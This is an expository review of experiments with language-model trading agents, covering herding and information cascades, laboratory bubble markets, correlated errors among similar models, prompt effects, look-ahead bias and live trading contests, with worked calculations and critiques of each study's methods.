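The bad signal cancels one of the good ones, which leaves a 70 per cent chance that the share is good. If the price is fixed at 50, the third trader should buy, for an expected profit of 20. The fourth trader knows that the third would have bought on either signal, so the third purchase adds no information. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and should also buy whatever its signal. This is an information cascade, in which traders ignore their own signals and so learn nothing more from one another's trades.

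A cascade can form on the wrong side. If a trader whose signal exactly offsets the earlier trades follows the signal, a buying cascade starts when purchases outnumber sales by two, and a selling cascade starts when sales outnumber purchases by two. The odds of a wrong cascade against a right one are 0.3² to 0.7², or 9 to 49, so about 16 per cent of cascades are wrong. That is lower than the 30 per cent error rate of a trader who relies on a single signal, but it doesn't fall as more traders join.

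If the price reflects the first two purchases, it is about 84 when the third trader arrives. The third trader still values the share at 70, so selling is now the better choice. When prices adjust fully, a good signal always puts a trader's estimate above the price and a bad signal puts it below. Traders should therefore follow their signals, and every trade reveals new information.

### When herding pays although the price moves

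Herding can still be the best choice if the price adjusts too slowly. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino created this situation in an experiment published in 2009. A computerised market maker set the price on the assumption that there was only a 15 per cent chance of any news about the share. Orders would be random without news, while 95 per cent of traders would have a signal if there was news. The market maker therefore treated each order as having only a 14 per cent chance of being informed, whereas a trader with a signal knew that there was news.

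One purchase raises the price from 50 to 54. A trader with a bad signal then values the share at 49 and should sell. A second purchase raises the price to 58. A trader who knows there is news then puts the chance of a good share at 84 per cent before looking at its own signal and at 69 per cent after seeing a bad one, so it should buy at 58 even with a bad signal. Trading against the majority on both good and bad signals is never the best choice in this model, because the price always moves too little.

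### The Federal Reserve experiment

In the Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (FEDS 2025-090), Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London, in four groups of eight. In each round, every participant stated what they would do at the current price after a good signal and after a bad one, and the computer then picked one participant to trade. Asking for both answers reveals herding directly, because someone who would buy on either signal is ignoring the signal.

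Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. They gave each agent the past trades and its own earlier decisions and reasons. The table shows results averaged across the four models.

| Decision | Professionals, full price adjustment | Models, full price adjustment | Professionals, slow price adjustment | Models, slow price adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
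| Buys on a good signal, sells on a bad one | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follows one signal, does not trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Makes the same trade on either signal | 19.0% | 9.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Does not trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Trades against both signals | 3.4% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

Making the same trade on either signal counts as herding only if it goes with the majority of earlier trades. The models never herded under either rule, and their 9.4 per cent consisted entirely of trades against the majority. The professionals sometimes herded and sometimes traded against the majority, but Hansen and Lee couldn't work out the professionals' exact herding rate from the published results. It was at most 19 per cent under full adjustment and 12 per cent under slow adjustment.

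The models sometimes failed to make the most profitable choice. When prices adjusted slowly, herding would have been best in 37 per cent of their decisions, but they never herded in those cases. When the price was fixed, as in the basic cascade, herding would have been best in 38 per cent of decisions, but the models followed their signals more than 99 per cent of the time. Hansen and Lee call following the signal "rational" in all these cases, so a model can score highly on that measure while making costly mistakes.

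The agents' written reasons suggest that most of them ignored the other traders. In 63 per cent of the explanations, the agent used only its own signal, valuing the share at 70 after a good one or 30 after a bad one. In one session, the price had fallen to 15.52 after four sales in a row, and two agents were willing to buy even on a bad signal. One reasoned that the share was worth 30, overlooking what those sales implied about the other traders' signals.

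This rule accounts for much of the table. An agent that values the share at 70 or 30, depending on its signal, follows that signal as long as the price stays between those figures, which it did under slow adjustment. Once the price leaves that range, the agent trades against the majority on both signals. Llama is an exception. It mentioned trends or past trades in 31 to 67 per cent of its explanations but still almost always followed its signal.

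The evidence that the models do better than the professionals is also weaker than the evidence that they don't herd. When Hansen and Lee ran ten sessions with full price adjustment instead of four, the models still didn't herd, but they followed both signals only 45 per cent of the time and traded against the majority on both signals 20 per cent of the time. The professionals' figures were almost the same, at 46 and 19 per cent.

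### Telling agents to herd or to maximise profit

Hansen and Lee also tested what they call optimal agents. According to the abstract, guiding agents towards profit-maximising decisions can make them herd. But when the program calculated that herding was best, the prompt also instructed the agent to follow the herd and trade regardless of its signal. With this prompt and slow price adjustment, the agents herded in 47 per cent of decisions. Nova Pro never herded, even when instructed to.

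The advice itself appears to be wrong in places. Claude 3.5 and Llama received it in every round except the first, or 87.5 per cent of their decisions, yet the calculation above shows that a trader with a bad signal should sell after a single purchase. Both models made the same trade on either signal in all those rounds, including some in which they traded against the majority or in which earlier purchases and sales were equal. Hansen and Lee describe such trades as unintended consequences of trying to make models behave optimally, but the models seem to have been following the prompt. Average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency, but that figure may also be unreliable if the program calculated profits and advice from the same estimates.

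Telling agents to maximise profit had little effect on herding. Under slow price adjustment, agents told to act as profit-maximising professional traders never herded, and those told to act as rational agents or robo-advisers herded in less than 1 per cent of decisions. Changing the value of the experimental currency from nothing to a million pounds per unit also made little difference.

### Signals in the wrong colours

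In the original experiment, white was the good signal and blue the bad one. Using green for good and red for bad barely changed the results, but swapping those two colours changed them greatly, even though the prompt still explained what each colour meant. With full price adjustment, the share of decisions that followed both signals fell to 20 per cent.

Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, selling on the good signal and buying on the bad one. Llama often bought on either colour. In one explanation, it correctly gave a 30 per cent chance that the share was worth 100 after a green signal, then put its expected value at 50. Claude 3.7, the only one of the four that Hansen and Lee ran with extended reasoning, was much less affected. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may not have this problem. Newer models may also draw better inferences from others' trades, which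 could make them herd more than these four did.

### Posts and rumours in TwinMarket

The Federal Reserve agents saw only short records of trades. In *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 100 GPT-4o agents also read and wrote posts on a simulated forum while trading ten Chinese share indexes over five months. The agents' orders moved the prices. Yang and colleagues used data from real users of the Chinese investment site Xueqiu to create the agents' personalities, including biases such as selling winning investments quickly.

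To test how information spreads, Yang and colleagues replaced some news with negative rumours and sent these to the best-connected agents. The ratio of sales to purchases rose from 0.495 to 0.997, meaning that agents went from buying about twice as often as they sold to buying and selling about equally. Prices fell sharply. The researchers describe this as panic selling.

The rumour test doesn't separate copying from a shared response to bad news, because the forum was running both in the runs with rumours and in those without. Falling prices could also have spread the pessimism. Repeating the test with the same agents, rumours and prices, but with other agents' posts hidden, would show how much the forum added.

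The software connects agents according to how much their past trading overlaps, then shows each agent posts from those most like it. If one agent's recent trades have a weight of 3 in banks and 1 in energy, and another's have a weight of 1 in each, their similarity is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. Connected agents would therefore trade alike even if nobody read the posts, so their similarity is not evidence of copying.

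### Acting alike without copying

Agents can also agree almost perfectly without exchanging messages. In one of Hansen and Lee's rounds, when the price was 30, every Claude 3.5 agent made the same calculation and decided not to trade on a bad signal.

In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) tested how much the choice of model affects agents' orders. They ran markets of 15 agents that saw prices and news but not the other traders' identities or reasoning. After the same announcement of a share issue, agents in all-Mistral markets placed only buy orders and agents in all-Qwen markets placed only sell orders, in all 30 runs. In markets that combined Mistral, Qwen and Llama, the orders were all on one side in only 4 of 30 runs. Because the news was the same and background orders kept the price almost constant, the model is the most likely cause of the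 difference.

Even a mixed market can become less varied when the news changes which agents trade. In one test, Li and Bandyopadhyay expanded a layoff announcement to explain its consequences and traders' reactions. Mistral's agents then traded at 75 per cent of opportunities, up from 14 per cent, and the whole market went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales. The agents ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may be less one-sided.

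Using models from different companies may not make agents' trades less alike. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), seven models responded to 64 market scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each model's trade explained by the gap between price and fundamental value, then measured how closely the remainders matched. The remainders matched more closely among more capable models, but pairs from the same company did not match significantly more closely than other pairs.

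If the remaining parts of *N* agents' trades each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N}+\rho\sigma^2.$$

Adding agents shrinks only the first term. Ross and colleagues estimate a variance of 0.021 for one model and a lower limit of 0.010 no matter how many are used, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Ten agents would reduce the variance to 0.011, and a thousand would reduce it only slightly more.

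The link with capability is less certain than the reported significance suggests. The 21 pairs come from seven models, so they are not independent. The scenarios also varied recent price trends and analysts' views, and a sensible response to those would remain in the trades after removing the effect of the price gap. Capable models' trades may therefore be correlated because the models all interpret the same scenario correctly. Weaker models may give noisier answers, which would lower their correlation even if they had the same underlying tendencies.

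### Whether less herding makes markets more stable

Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI could lead to fewer bubbles because the agents herd less than people. Part of the argument is sound, since traders who follow their own signals keep adding information to the price. But the models sometimes traded against the majority regardless of their own signal, which hides a trader's information just as herding does.

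A bigger problem is that the experiment gave each agent its own signal, with independent errors, whereas copies of one model reading the same report may all make the same mistake. Suppose 100 copies ignore the other traders but all interpret a report the same way, and are right 70 per cent of the time. They will all be wrong 30 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for the cascade in the earlier example. A market without herding can therefore be wrong more often than one with it. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) makes the related point that market rules that work well when traders make independent errors may fail when the errors are shared.

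Ross and colleagues tested shared errors in a simulated market that mixed copies of one model with traders who placed random orders. The agents saw a signal of the share's value and recent prices, but not one another's orders. When the market commentary was neutral, the agents kept the price closer to fundamental value than random traders did. When every agent read commentary claiming that the value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large in all-agent markets as in markets with only random traders. The agents could make the same error without copying one another because they had all read the same misleading commentary.

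That commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the result partly measures how readily they follow instructions in what they read. Each setting had only three runs. The test still shows that agents can produce an unstable market without watching one another.

Shared selling rules, like shared beliefs, could harm real markets. Xia and colleagues list simultaneous automatic sales as a plausible risk of using similar models. Under the Opus agents' plan to halve their semiconductor holdings, the same signal would have triggered ten sell orders. Those orders could not have moved the price in Fayaz and colleagues' test because the money was simulated.

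## Running a whole market of agents: bubbles and crashes

When agents' own orders set the price of an asset, a shared habit can push the price far from the asset's fundamental value. A bubble is a sustained rise of the price above that value. Bubbles are hard to identify in real markets because nobody knows the fundamental value. In 1988 the economists Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams avoided this problem by creating a share whose value anyone could calculate. Volunteers traded it for a fixed number of periods, and it paid a random dividend after each one. Prices often climbed well above the share's value and crashed towards the end.

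### A share worth 14

In the usual version of that experiment, the share loses value every period because fewer dividends remain. If it pays an average dividend of 0.7 in each of 20 periods and cash earns no interest, it is worth 14 at the start and 0.7 before the last dividend. Some bubbles in human markets may form because traders don't notice the decline. Michael Kirchler, Jürgen Huber and Thomas Stöckl reported in 2012 that mispricing shrank when they described the share as stock in a gold mine that would run out.

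Henning and colleagues, and Ouyang and Sui, gave language models a version that removes the decline by adding 5 per cent interest on cash and a final buyback at 14 per share. In the last period, a share brings in 14.7 on average (a dividend of 0.7 plus the buyback), and 14 in cash also grows to 14.7, so the share is worth 14 at the start of that period. Repeating the calculation backwards gives 14 for every earlier period.

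To do as well as cash, a share bought at price $P$ must on average be worth

$$1.05P - 0.7$$

one period later. That is 20.3 for a share bought at 20, and 30.8 for one bought at 30. The higher the price goes, the faster it has to rise, although every trader knows that the experimenters will pay only 14 in the end.

### How a call auction sets the price

Both teams use a call auction. The agents submit their orders at the same time, and the software picks the single price at which the most shares change hands. Suppose agent A bids for 3 shares at up to 17 each, B for 2 at up to 15, and C for 4 at up to 13. D offers 2 shares at 12 or more, and E offers 3 at 15 or more. The software sets the price at 15, and A and B buy the 5 shares that D and E sell.

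| Possible price | Shares bidders would buy | Shares sellers would sell | Shares traded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 13 | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 17 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

A and B buy the five shares that D and E sell, and C gets nothing. Every share trades at 15, even though A would have paid 17 and D would have accepted 12.

If the highest bid is below the lowest offer, no shares change hands, and the software reports the midpoint as the price. With a highest bid of 14 and a lowest offer of 20, the agents would see a price of 17 in the next round, even though nobody had paid it.

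### Smaller bubbles than people make

Henning and colleagues ran three 30-period markets for each of six models, and 19 markets with a total of 342 people. They measured mispricing as the mean squared gap between the price and 14. The square root of that figure gives a typical gap in units of price.

The mean squared gap between price and fundamental value was 429.8 for the average human price, which is a typical gap of about 21. Human prices averaged 31 and went as high as 102. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean squared gap was 0.54 and GPT-4o's was 0.79, so their prices were usually within 1 of the fundamental value. Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.1), Mistral Large (5.7), Grok-2 (17.3) and GPT-3.5 (26.4) had larger gaps than those two models, but much smaller ones than humans.

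Only some of the models' errors looked like human bubbles. Grok-2's price rose to 22 and then fell back. Mistral's rose less and ended below 14. Gemini's first fell below 14 and later recovered. GPT-3.5's price rose slowly without crashing while trading almost stopped, so some of its later prices may be midpoints between unfilled orders. Its score is also doubtful, because elsewhere in the same paper GPT-3.5's prices average 16.5 and never exceed 20, which implies a mean squared gap of about 7.

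The comparison with humans is also imperfect, because people had 20 seconds to enter their orders and chose between lotteries after every round, while the models had no time limit or second task. Time pressure may explain part of the human mispricing.

### The same models with larger bubbles

Ouyang and Sui ran a 20-period version with fourteen models and found much larger differences between them. The table covers ten of the models. The other four each had a mean squared gap below 0.4 when trading with copies of themselves.

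| Model | Mean squared gap, single-model markets | Typical gap | Mean squared gap, mixed markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 113.8 | 10.7 | 99.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 106.0 | 10.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.7 | 7.0 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 5.3 | 21.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.3 | 5.2 | 29.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.6 | 2.9 | 15.4 |
| Grok 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
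| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.2 | 8.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 2.0 |

Averaged over all the models, the price rose above 14 in the early rounds and later came back down, with trading heaviest near the peak. But the typical gap for the worst model was only about half the human gap in Henning and colleagues' experiment. The two papers' conclusions differ more than their results on how models compare with people.

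Some of the calmest markets must have been calm because the agents hardly traded. In the DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 markets, all 20 agents had practically identical wealth throughout. If one agent had sold a share to another at 14, their wealth would have differed after the next dividend, which is either 0.3 more or 0.3 less than the interest on 14 in cash. A price of 14 in such a market shows that no agent placed a foolish order that another would accept, but it doesn't show that the agents would correct a wrong price.

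The choice of models explains only part of the disagreement between the two studies. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appear in both, and their mean squared gaps were about 35 times as large in Ouyang and Sui's markets. The number of periods can't explain this, because spreading a bubble of the same size and length over 30 periods instead of 20 would lower the average by only a third. A longer market also gives traders more money to bid with. An agent that never trades starts with 25 in cash per share and has about 89 after 20 periods and 155 after 30.

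Ouyang and Sui told their agents that a share is always worth exactly 14, which should have kept prices closer to 14. Henning and colleagues left their agents to calculate the value, but warned them more than once about still holding shares near the end that they had bought for more than 14, which should also have discouraged high prices.

Two other differences could favour larger bubbles in the later study. Ouyang and Sui showed their agents only the last three periods of market history, so after a few rounds of rising prices, agents could no longer see the original price of 14 unless they had written it in their notes. Their reply format also accepted any price above zero, whereas Henning and colleagues gave agents a permitted range for each round's orders. In the human version, that range was 20 per cent either side of the last price, so the price would take at least four rounds to double.

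Chance may also matter, since Henning and colleagues ran only three markets per model. The cause is still unknown because neither team varied the history, the price range and the warnings one at a time, though an experiment that did so would cost little.

### Following the trend

To see why prices rise, Ouyang and Sui tested how agents' forecasts depend on recent returns. After a 10 per cent rise, agents expect the return over the next ten periods to be 4.4 percentage points higher than if the price had not changed, controlling for the agent, the round and the market. A rise one period earlier has nearly as large an effect per percentage point, and a rise four periods back has none. A trader who relied on the fundamental value would forecast a fall whenever the price was above 14.

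The paper describes the agents as projecting short trends into long-term shifts, because the effect of the latest return grows with the length of the forecast, but longer forecasts also cover more periods. Without the controls for round and market, a 10 per cent rise adds 3.9 percentage points to the return the agents expect over the next two periods, 5.5 over five and 6.1 over ten. The agents therefore expect most of the extra rise within two periods and little after the fifth, which is a milder mistake than projecting the trend over the long term.

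The agents' optimism doesn't always move the price, because expecting a rise creates a bubble only if they then bid more for the shares. In Henning and colleagues' markets, GPT-4o's forecasts for ten rounds ahead averaged 17.1, about 2 too high, although the price stayed close to 15. GPT-3.5's forecasts averaged 25.3, about 9 too high.

Bids that the auction can't fill help predict the next price. In the worked example, agents bid for 9 shares and offered 5, an excess of 4. C got no shares and may bid more next time. Smith, Suchanek and Williams found that prices in markets of people tended to rise after bids exceeded offers, and Ouyang and Sui found the same in markets of agents. An excess of 40 was associated with a price rise of 0.3 to 0.7 in the following period, depending on the controls. The excess alone accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in price changes.

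Together these results suggest a loop in which a price rise leads agents to forecast another, they bid for more shares, and the unfilled bids push the price up again. Ouyang and Sui tested each step on combined data from all fourteen models. The price barely moved in six of the models' own markets, so the loop probably describes the other eight.

### Bubbles made only of forecasts

In the market that Saxena and colleagues built for *Machine Spirits*, agents don't place orders, but their forecasts and the price still affect each other. The market sets the price by adding 3 to the average of six agents' forecasts and dividing the sum by 1.05. The fundamental value is 60. In each period, the agents forecast the next period's price before the market sets the current one. They don't know the formula, and they learn that forecasts above 1,000 are not allowed only if they submit one. The design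 copies an experiment with people that Cars Hommes and colleagues published in 2008.

Suppose the latest known price is 300 and has been growing by 10 per cent a period. If everyone expects that growth to continue for two more periods, they forecast 300 × 1.1² = 363. The next price is then (363 + 3)/1.05 = 349, a rise of 16 per cent, so the trend accelerates because everyone expected it to continue. If the price had been growing by 3 per cent, the next price would be 306, a rise of only 2 per cent, and the trend would begin to fade. Mild extrapolation therefore brings the price back towards 60, and a bubble needs agents that project steep growth.

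Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models over 50 periods and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment had produced one. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think produced a bubble in every run, and Qwen3-32B did so in 40 per cent of its runs. OLMO-Think's prices peaked at about 950 on average. The other ten models produced no bubbles, although seven of them made biased forecasts. Of the other three, Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 in every period, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini stayed very close to 60.

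Bubbles came mainly from models with mid-range scores on maths and science tests. The weakest models didn't project trends steeply enough, and the most capable mostly worked out that the asset was worth 60. An experiment on Qwen3-14B supports the explanation for the weakest models. It produced a bubble in all 20 runs when it could reason at length before answering, and in none of 40 when the researchers switched that reasoning off. With reasoning off but an added instruction to look for accelerating trends, it produced a bubble in 52 per cent of 40 runs. More reasoning made this model's market less stable because the model used it to fit steeper curves. The explanation for the most capable models rests on only a few models, and o3 doesn't fit it, because o3 is capable but its markets always had a bubble.

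### Mixing models

A market of identical agents is unlikely outside a laboratory. Henning and colleagues put four copies of each of their six models into one market and ran it three times. The price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a noticeable bubble in the other. Average final wealth differed little between models, ranging from 669 to 690. An agent that never traded would finish with about 674 on average, so even the best model gained very little from trading.

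In Ouyang and Sui's two-model markets, pairing a model with a stable one often reduced mispricing. The mean squared gap fell by half for GPT-4o mini and from 18.5 to 2.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it hardly improved for Llama 3.1, and several models that had priced the share almost perfectly on their own did worse when paired.

Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, formed bubbles on their own. A bubble appeared in 52 per cent of the mixed runs, and in 12 per cent of them the volatility was concentrated in the second half. If Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed about 657. It went well above that, so at least one of them must have stopped forecasting the value it had found by itself.

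Saxena and colleagues placed a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting a price of 60, then switched to following the trend. This was sensible because a forecast that misses by 7 or more earns nothing, so an agent that keeps forecasting 60 while the price is 500 earns nothing. Gemini, which wrote about what the other forecasters would probably do, earned an average of 536 points a period out of a possible 1,300, compared with 320 for GPT-5 mini.

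In an all-Qwen market, the price took 6.6 periods to reach its peak and 8.6 to fall by half. Adding Gemini shortened these times to 6.1 and 5.9, while adding GPT-5 mini lengthened both to 9.2. Gemini, which was better at predicting the bubble, also made it sharper. A model's behaviour among its own copies is thus a poor predictor of its behaviour among other models, and adding a more capable model doesn't reliably steady the price.

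### Agents with assigned strategies

Giving each agent a role also creates variety. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market in which a short instruction makes an agent a value investor, a momentum trader, a market maker or a speculator. Agents see other traders' orders, and unfilled orders can stay open from one round to the next. The average dividend is 1.40 and interest is 5 per cent, so a share is worth 28. In some simulations nobody buys the shares back, which removes the final payment that brings prices back to the share's value.

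Several of these markets open at the wrong price. One opened at 56, but its first trades were at 28, and two rounds later the price was 29. The speculator's prompt did not give the share's value, but the speculator divided 1.40 by 0.05, got 28, and offered to sell at 29.50.

In a five-round test of manipulation, agents could post messages and trade a share that opened at 28. Two influencers were told to move the price, four agents were told to follow the crowd, and the rest were two value investors and a contrarian. The influencers called the share cheap, the followers bought, and the price reached 30.80, 10 per cent above value. The value investors sold to the followers. The influencers then called the share expensive, and the price fell.

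Lopez-Lira reports that agents keep to their assigned strategy even when it loses money, and that they don't try to make money unless told to. This makes the market useful for studying how a given mix of strategies affects prices. We can learn little from it about how the models would choose to trade on their own, because the agents were following instructions.

### Prompts that enlarge or shrink a bubble

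Ouyang and Sui also tried to change prices by adding instructions for every agent in the market. For each of twenty habits that economists have linked to bubbles, they wrote one prompt to encourage it and one to discourage it. The reported results range from 14 to 23, compared with 17.0 without any added instruction. These figures are almost certainly average share prices. The paper describes them as changes in how strongly the agents' reasoning shows each habit, but those scores run only from 0 to 1.

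| Habit | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that this time is different | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Following price trends instead of news | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Buying to resell to someone else at a higher price | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Extrapolating past prices | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Following the crowd | 17.1 | 16.5 |
| Loss aversion | 14.1 | 16.8 |

The first three encouraging prompts raised the price's excess over 14 from 3 to more than 8. Discouraging extrapolation removed three quarters of the excess. Encouraging loss aversion removed nearly all of it, more than any prompt meant to discourage a habit. The effect of encouraging extrapolation could be due to chance (t = 1.70), and neither crowd-following prompt had a clear effect.

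Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require calming instructions in commercial trading agents. The effects are large enough to make this worth testing, but the prompts come close to dictating the trades. One tells agents to give less weight to recent trends and put the constant fundamental value first. In this market that value is known to be 14, whereas a real trading agent would have to estimate it. The agents' responses to prompts also don't explain why bubbles form without them. Encouraging the belief that "this time is different" raised the price the most, but that belief was no more common in the agents' notes during bubbles than at other times.

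### Appetite for risk, mistaken forecasts or confusion

A taste for risk can't explain a large bubble, because the dividends are too steady. In the first of 20 periods, a share that paid the high dividend every time until the buyback would have a present value of 17.7, and the chance of that is about one in a million. No appetite for dividend risk could justify paying 20. A typical gap of 10.7, as in the Llama 3.1 markets, means prices near 25 if the share is overpriced. Buyers at that price must either expect to resell or have made a mistake.

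Some prices do show confusion. In the last period nobody can resell, and a share is worth only 15/1.05 = 14.3 even with a high dividend, so anyone who buys at 15 or more is certain to do worse than by holding cash. Prices can also be clearly too low. In a 30-period market, a share held to the end is worth at least 9.4, even if every dividend is low, but Gemini 1.5 Pro's price fell as low as 7 in Henning and colleagues' markets. At that price, a share held to the end is certain to beat cash, so even the most cautious trader should buy.

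Between those extremes, the agents' own notes suggest that many bought to resell. Ouyang and Sui scored these notes with DeepSeek, as they had for the disposition effect. When the price was above 14, the notes scored 0.21 higher on expecting to resell at a higher price and 0.18 higher on following momentum. They conclude that the agents knew the share was overpriced and bought it anyway.

The scores may be biased, though, because the scoring model's instructions included the current price relative to value and the recent returns, which showed when there was a bubble. Agents also have more reason to write about overpricing when a share is overpriced. A fairer test would hide the price from the scoring model.

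In Saxena and colleagues' market, agents only forecast prices. A forecast of 400 is above the asset's value, but it may still predict the next price correctly, depending on what the other agents forecast.

Attitude to risk still matters once a bubble is under way. An agent that buys at 20 hoping to sell at 22 risks being left with a share worth 14, so a cautious agent may refuse to buy even if it expects the price to rise. This could be why encouraging loss aversion brought the average price down to 14.1. Comparing agents with the same forecasts would separate the effect of risk attitude from the effect of belief. The share price alone can't separate them, because it may settle near 14 whether the agents are bold and expect no rise or timid and expect a large one.

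### Whether the models know the experiment

Language models are trained on the kind of text that describes these experiments, including their correct answers and famous bubbles. To check for this, Saxena and colleagues showed each model the instructions and asked where they came from. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash identified the original paper and its authors. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the main result but did not identify the paper. The other ten models gave no sign of recognising the experiment.

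Signs of prior exposure to the experiment also appeared during play. The word "laboratory" appeared in 311 of o3's 1,800 explanations, and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes referred to the price formula, which nobody had given it. This gave Gemini an advantage over Qwen3-14B and may explain part of its higher earnings.

The four models that identified the paper behaved differently. o3 always produced a bubble, while the other three kept prices at or near 60 when trading with their own copies. When asked how high the human bubbles went, the models mostly guessed between 100 and 300, far below the actual peaks near 1,000, so they were evidently not replaying the human data. But a model that knows the textbook answer could forecast 60 for that reason alone, so recognition could more easily explain the calm markets than the bubbles. Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles most resembled the human ones, showed no sign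 of recognising the experiment.

Ouyang and Sui accept that their models' training data may have included accounts of the 1988 experiment, and they don't claim to settle how much this matters. They argue that the models aren't simply imitating, because they differ widely, respond to prompts and produce patterns that arise only when many agents interact. The first two points are weak, because models trained on different text would also imitate differently, and a model that imitates can still respond to prompts. The third is better, but agents that had each learned to act like a trader in a bubble could produce the same patterns together.

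Changing the buyback price would be a more direct check. In every version with a buyback at 14, dividing the average dividend by the interest rate gives the right value. If the experimenters instead bought shares back at 20 after 20 periods, a share would be worth 16.3 in the first period and 19.7 in the last. A model that worked through the payments would give rising values, while one that had only learned the textbook formula would still answer 14.

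## Reading risk-taking from live contests and deployed agents

Prior knowledge is a bigger problem when agents trade real shares, because a model's training text can include the prices used in a replay. If a model is tested in 2026 on prices from March 2020, its training text may already describe the crash and the recovery that followed. Researchers call this look-ahead bias, and it is the main reason they have moved from replaying old prices to live trading.

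Look-ahead bias distorts measures of risk-taking as well as profits. If an agent remembers that a share doubled, buying it involves no risk, so even a very cautious agent would put everything into it. Anyone who saw only the order would wrongly conclude that the agent was willing to take a large risk.

### Remembered prices

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, tested for memorisation by replacing Chinese companies' stock codes and the calendar dates with made-up labels, leaving the price data unchanged. To check whether models could see through the labels, they asked ten of them to identify the stock and the date. The best model got both roughly right in 1.5 per cent of cases.

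When Step-3.5-Flash could see the real stock codes, it called one share a "defensive blue-chip" and decided to buy more, although its prompt contained nothing about the company's business. It declined to trade in all 25 trials with the codes hidden, even though Zhu and colleagues say the numbers were the same. In their main tests, however, the model kept trading with names and dates disguised whenever it had price data, and stayed in cash only when it had none. The 25 refusals may therefore come from trials without price data, where refusing was sensible. The disguise also barely changed the model's returns when it could use research tools, with a median of −2.1 per cent with real names and dates and −1.8 per cent without them.

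Other tests found larger effects. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) searched for prompts that bring up a model's memories of past prices, then reduced the influence of those memories on its answers. They applied this correction to five small models trading shares in five very large companies. In the period covered by training, the correction cut the most affected model's returns by an average of 67 per cent. It made little difference to the three larger models' returns in 2025, after that period.

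*DatedGPT* (2026) reports a smaller bias. It compares models trained only on text from before a cutoff date with versions also trained on later text. For portfolios based on one model's reading of the news, the later text raised the average return from 0.283 to 0.330 per cent and the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65. Memory probably helps less when a model judges the tone of a news item than when it trades a famous share whose history appears often in its training text.

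Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Profit Mirage*, report that most systems' high returns disappear once the test moves past the end of the model's training data. This could happen because the models remembered earlier outcomes, or because the later market was harder. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a more direct check: asking the model about an outcome without giving it any information from the time. The model can then answer correctly only from its training, and signs of recall fall sharply for outcomes after the training data ends.

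Returns don't measure skill even when the effect of memory is removed. Zhu and colleagues divided the returns of ten agents given disguised data between January 2024 and April 2026 into three parts: the movement of the whole market, broad styles such as a preference for volatile shares, and the choice of individual shares. The choice of individual shares contributed close to zero for one model and a negative amount for the other nine, so most of what the agents earned came from the kinds of risk they held.

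### What live trading gains and gives up

Live trading removes look-ahead bias because no model can have trained on future prices. Trading with real money also involves real fees and orders that fill at worse prices than expected. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) used live data to avoid look-ahead bias and found that models differed in risk appetite and in how they divided their money.

Researchers have less control over live trading than over a simulation. They can run a simulated market fifty times with one sentence of the prompt changed, but they can't rerun a week of real trading. Two contests held a month apart usually differ in their assets, prompts, tools and model versions, as well as in whether prices are rising.

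The software around a model can affect risk-taking more than the model itself. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compares four agent designs in live share and cryptocurrency markets. The designs ranged from aggressive to conservative, and changing the underlying model made less difference. Part of the difference between designs was built in, because the researchers had given two of them different risk styles.

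### Six models trading cryptocurrency

The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the company Nof1. In its first season, from 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each received $10,000 of real money to trade perpetual futures on Bitcoin and five other coins. These contracts follow the price of a coin and never expire. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account every two or three minutes, with an instruction to maximise profit. It could bet on a rise (go long), bet on a fall (go short), hold or close. It received no news and no record of its past decisions, apart from its open positions and their exit plans. It could not enlarge or partly close an open position.

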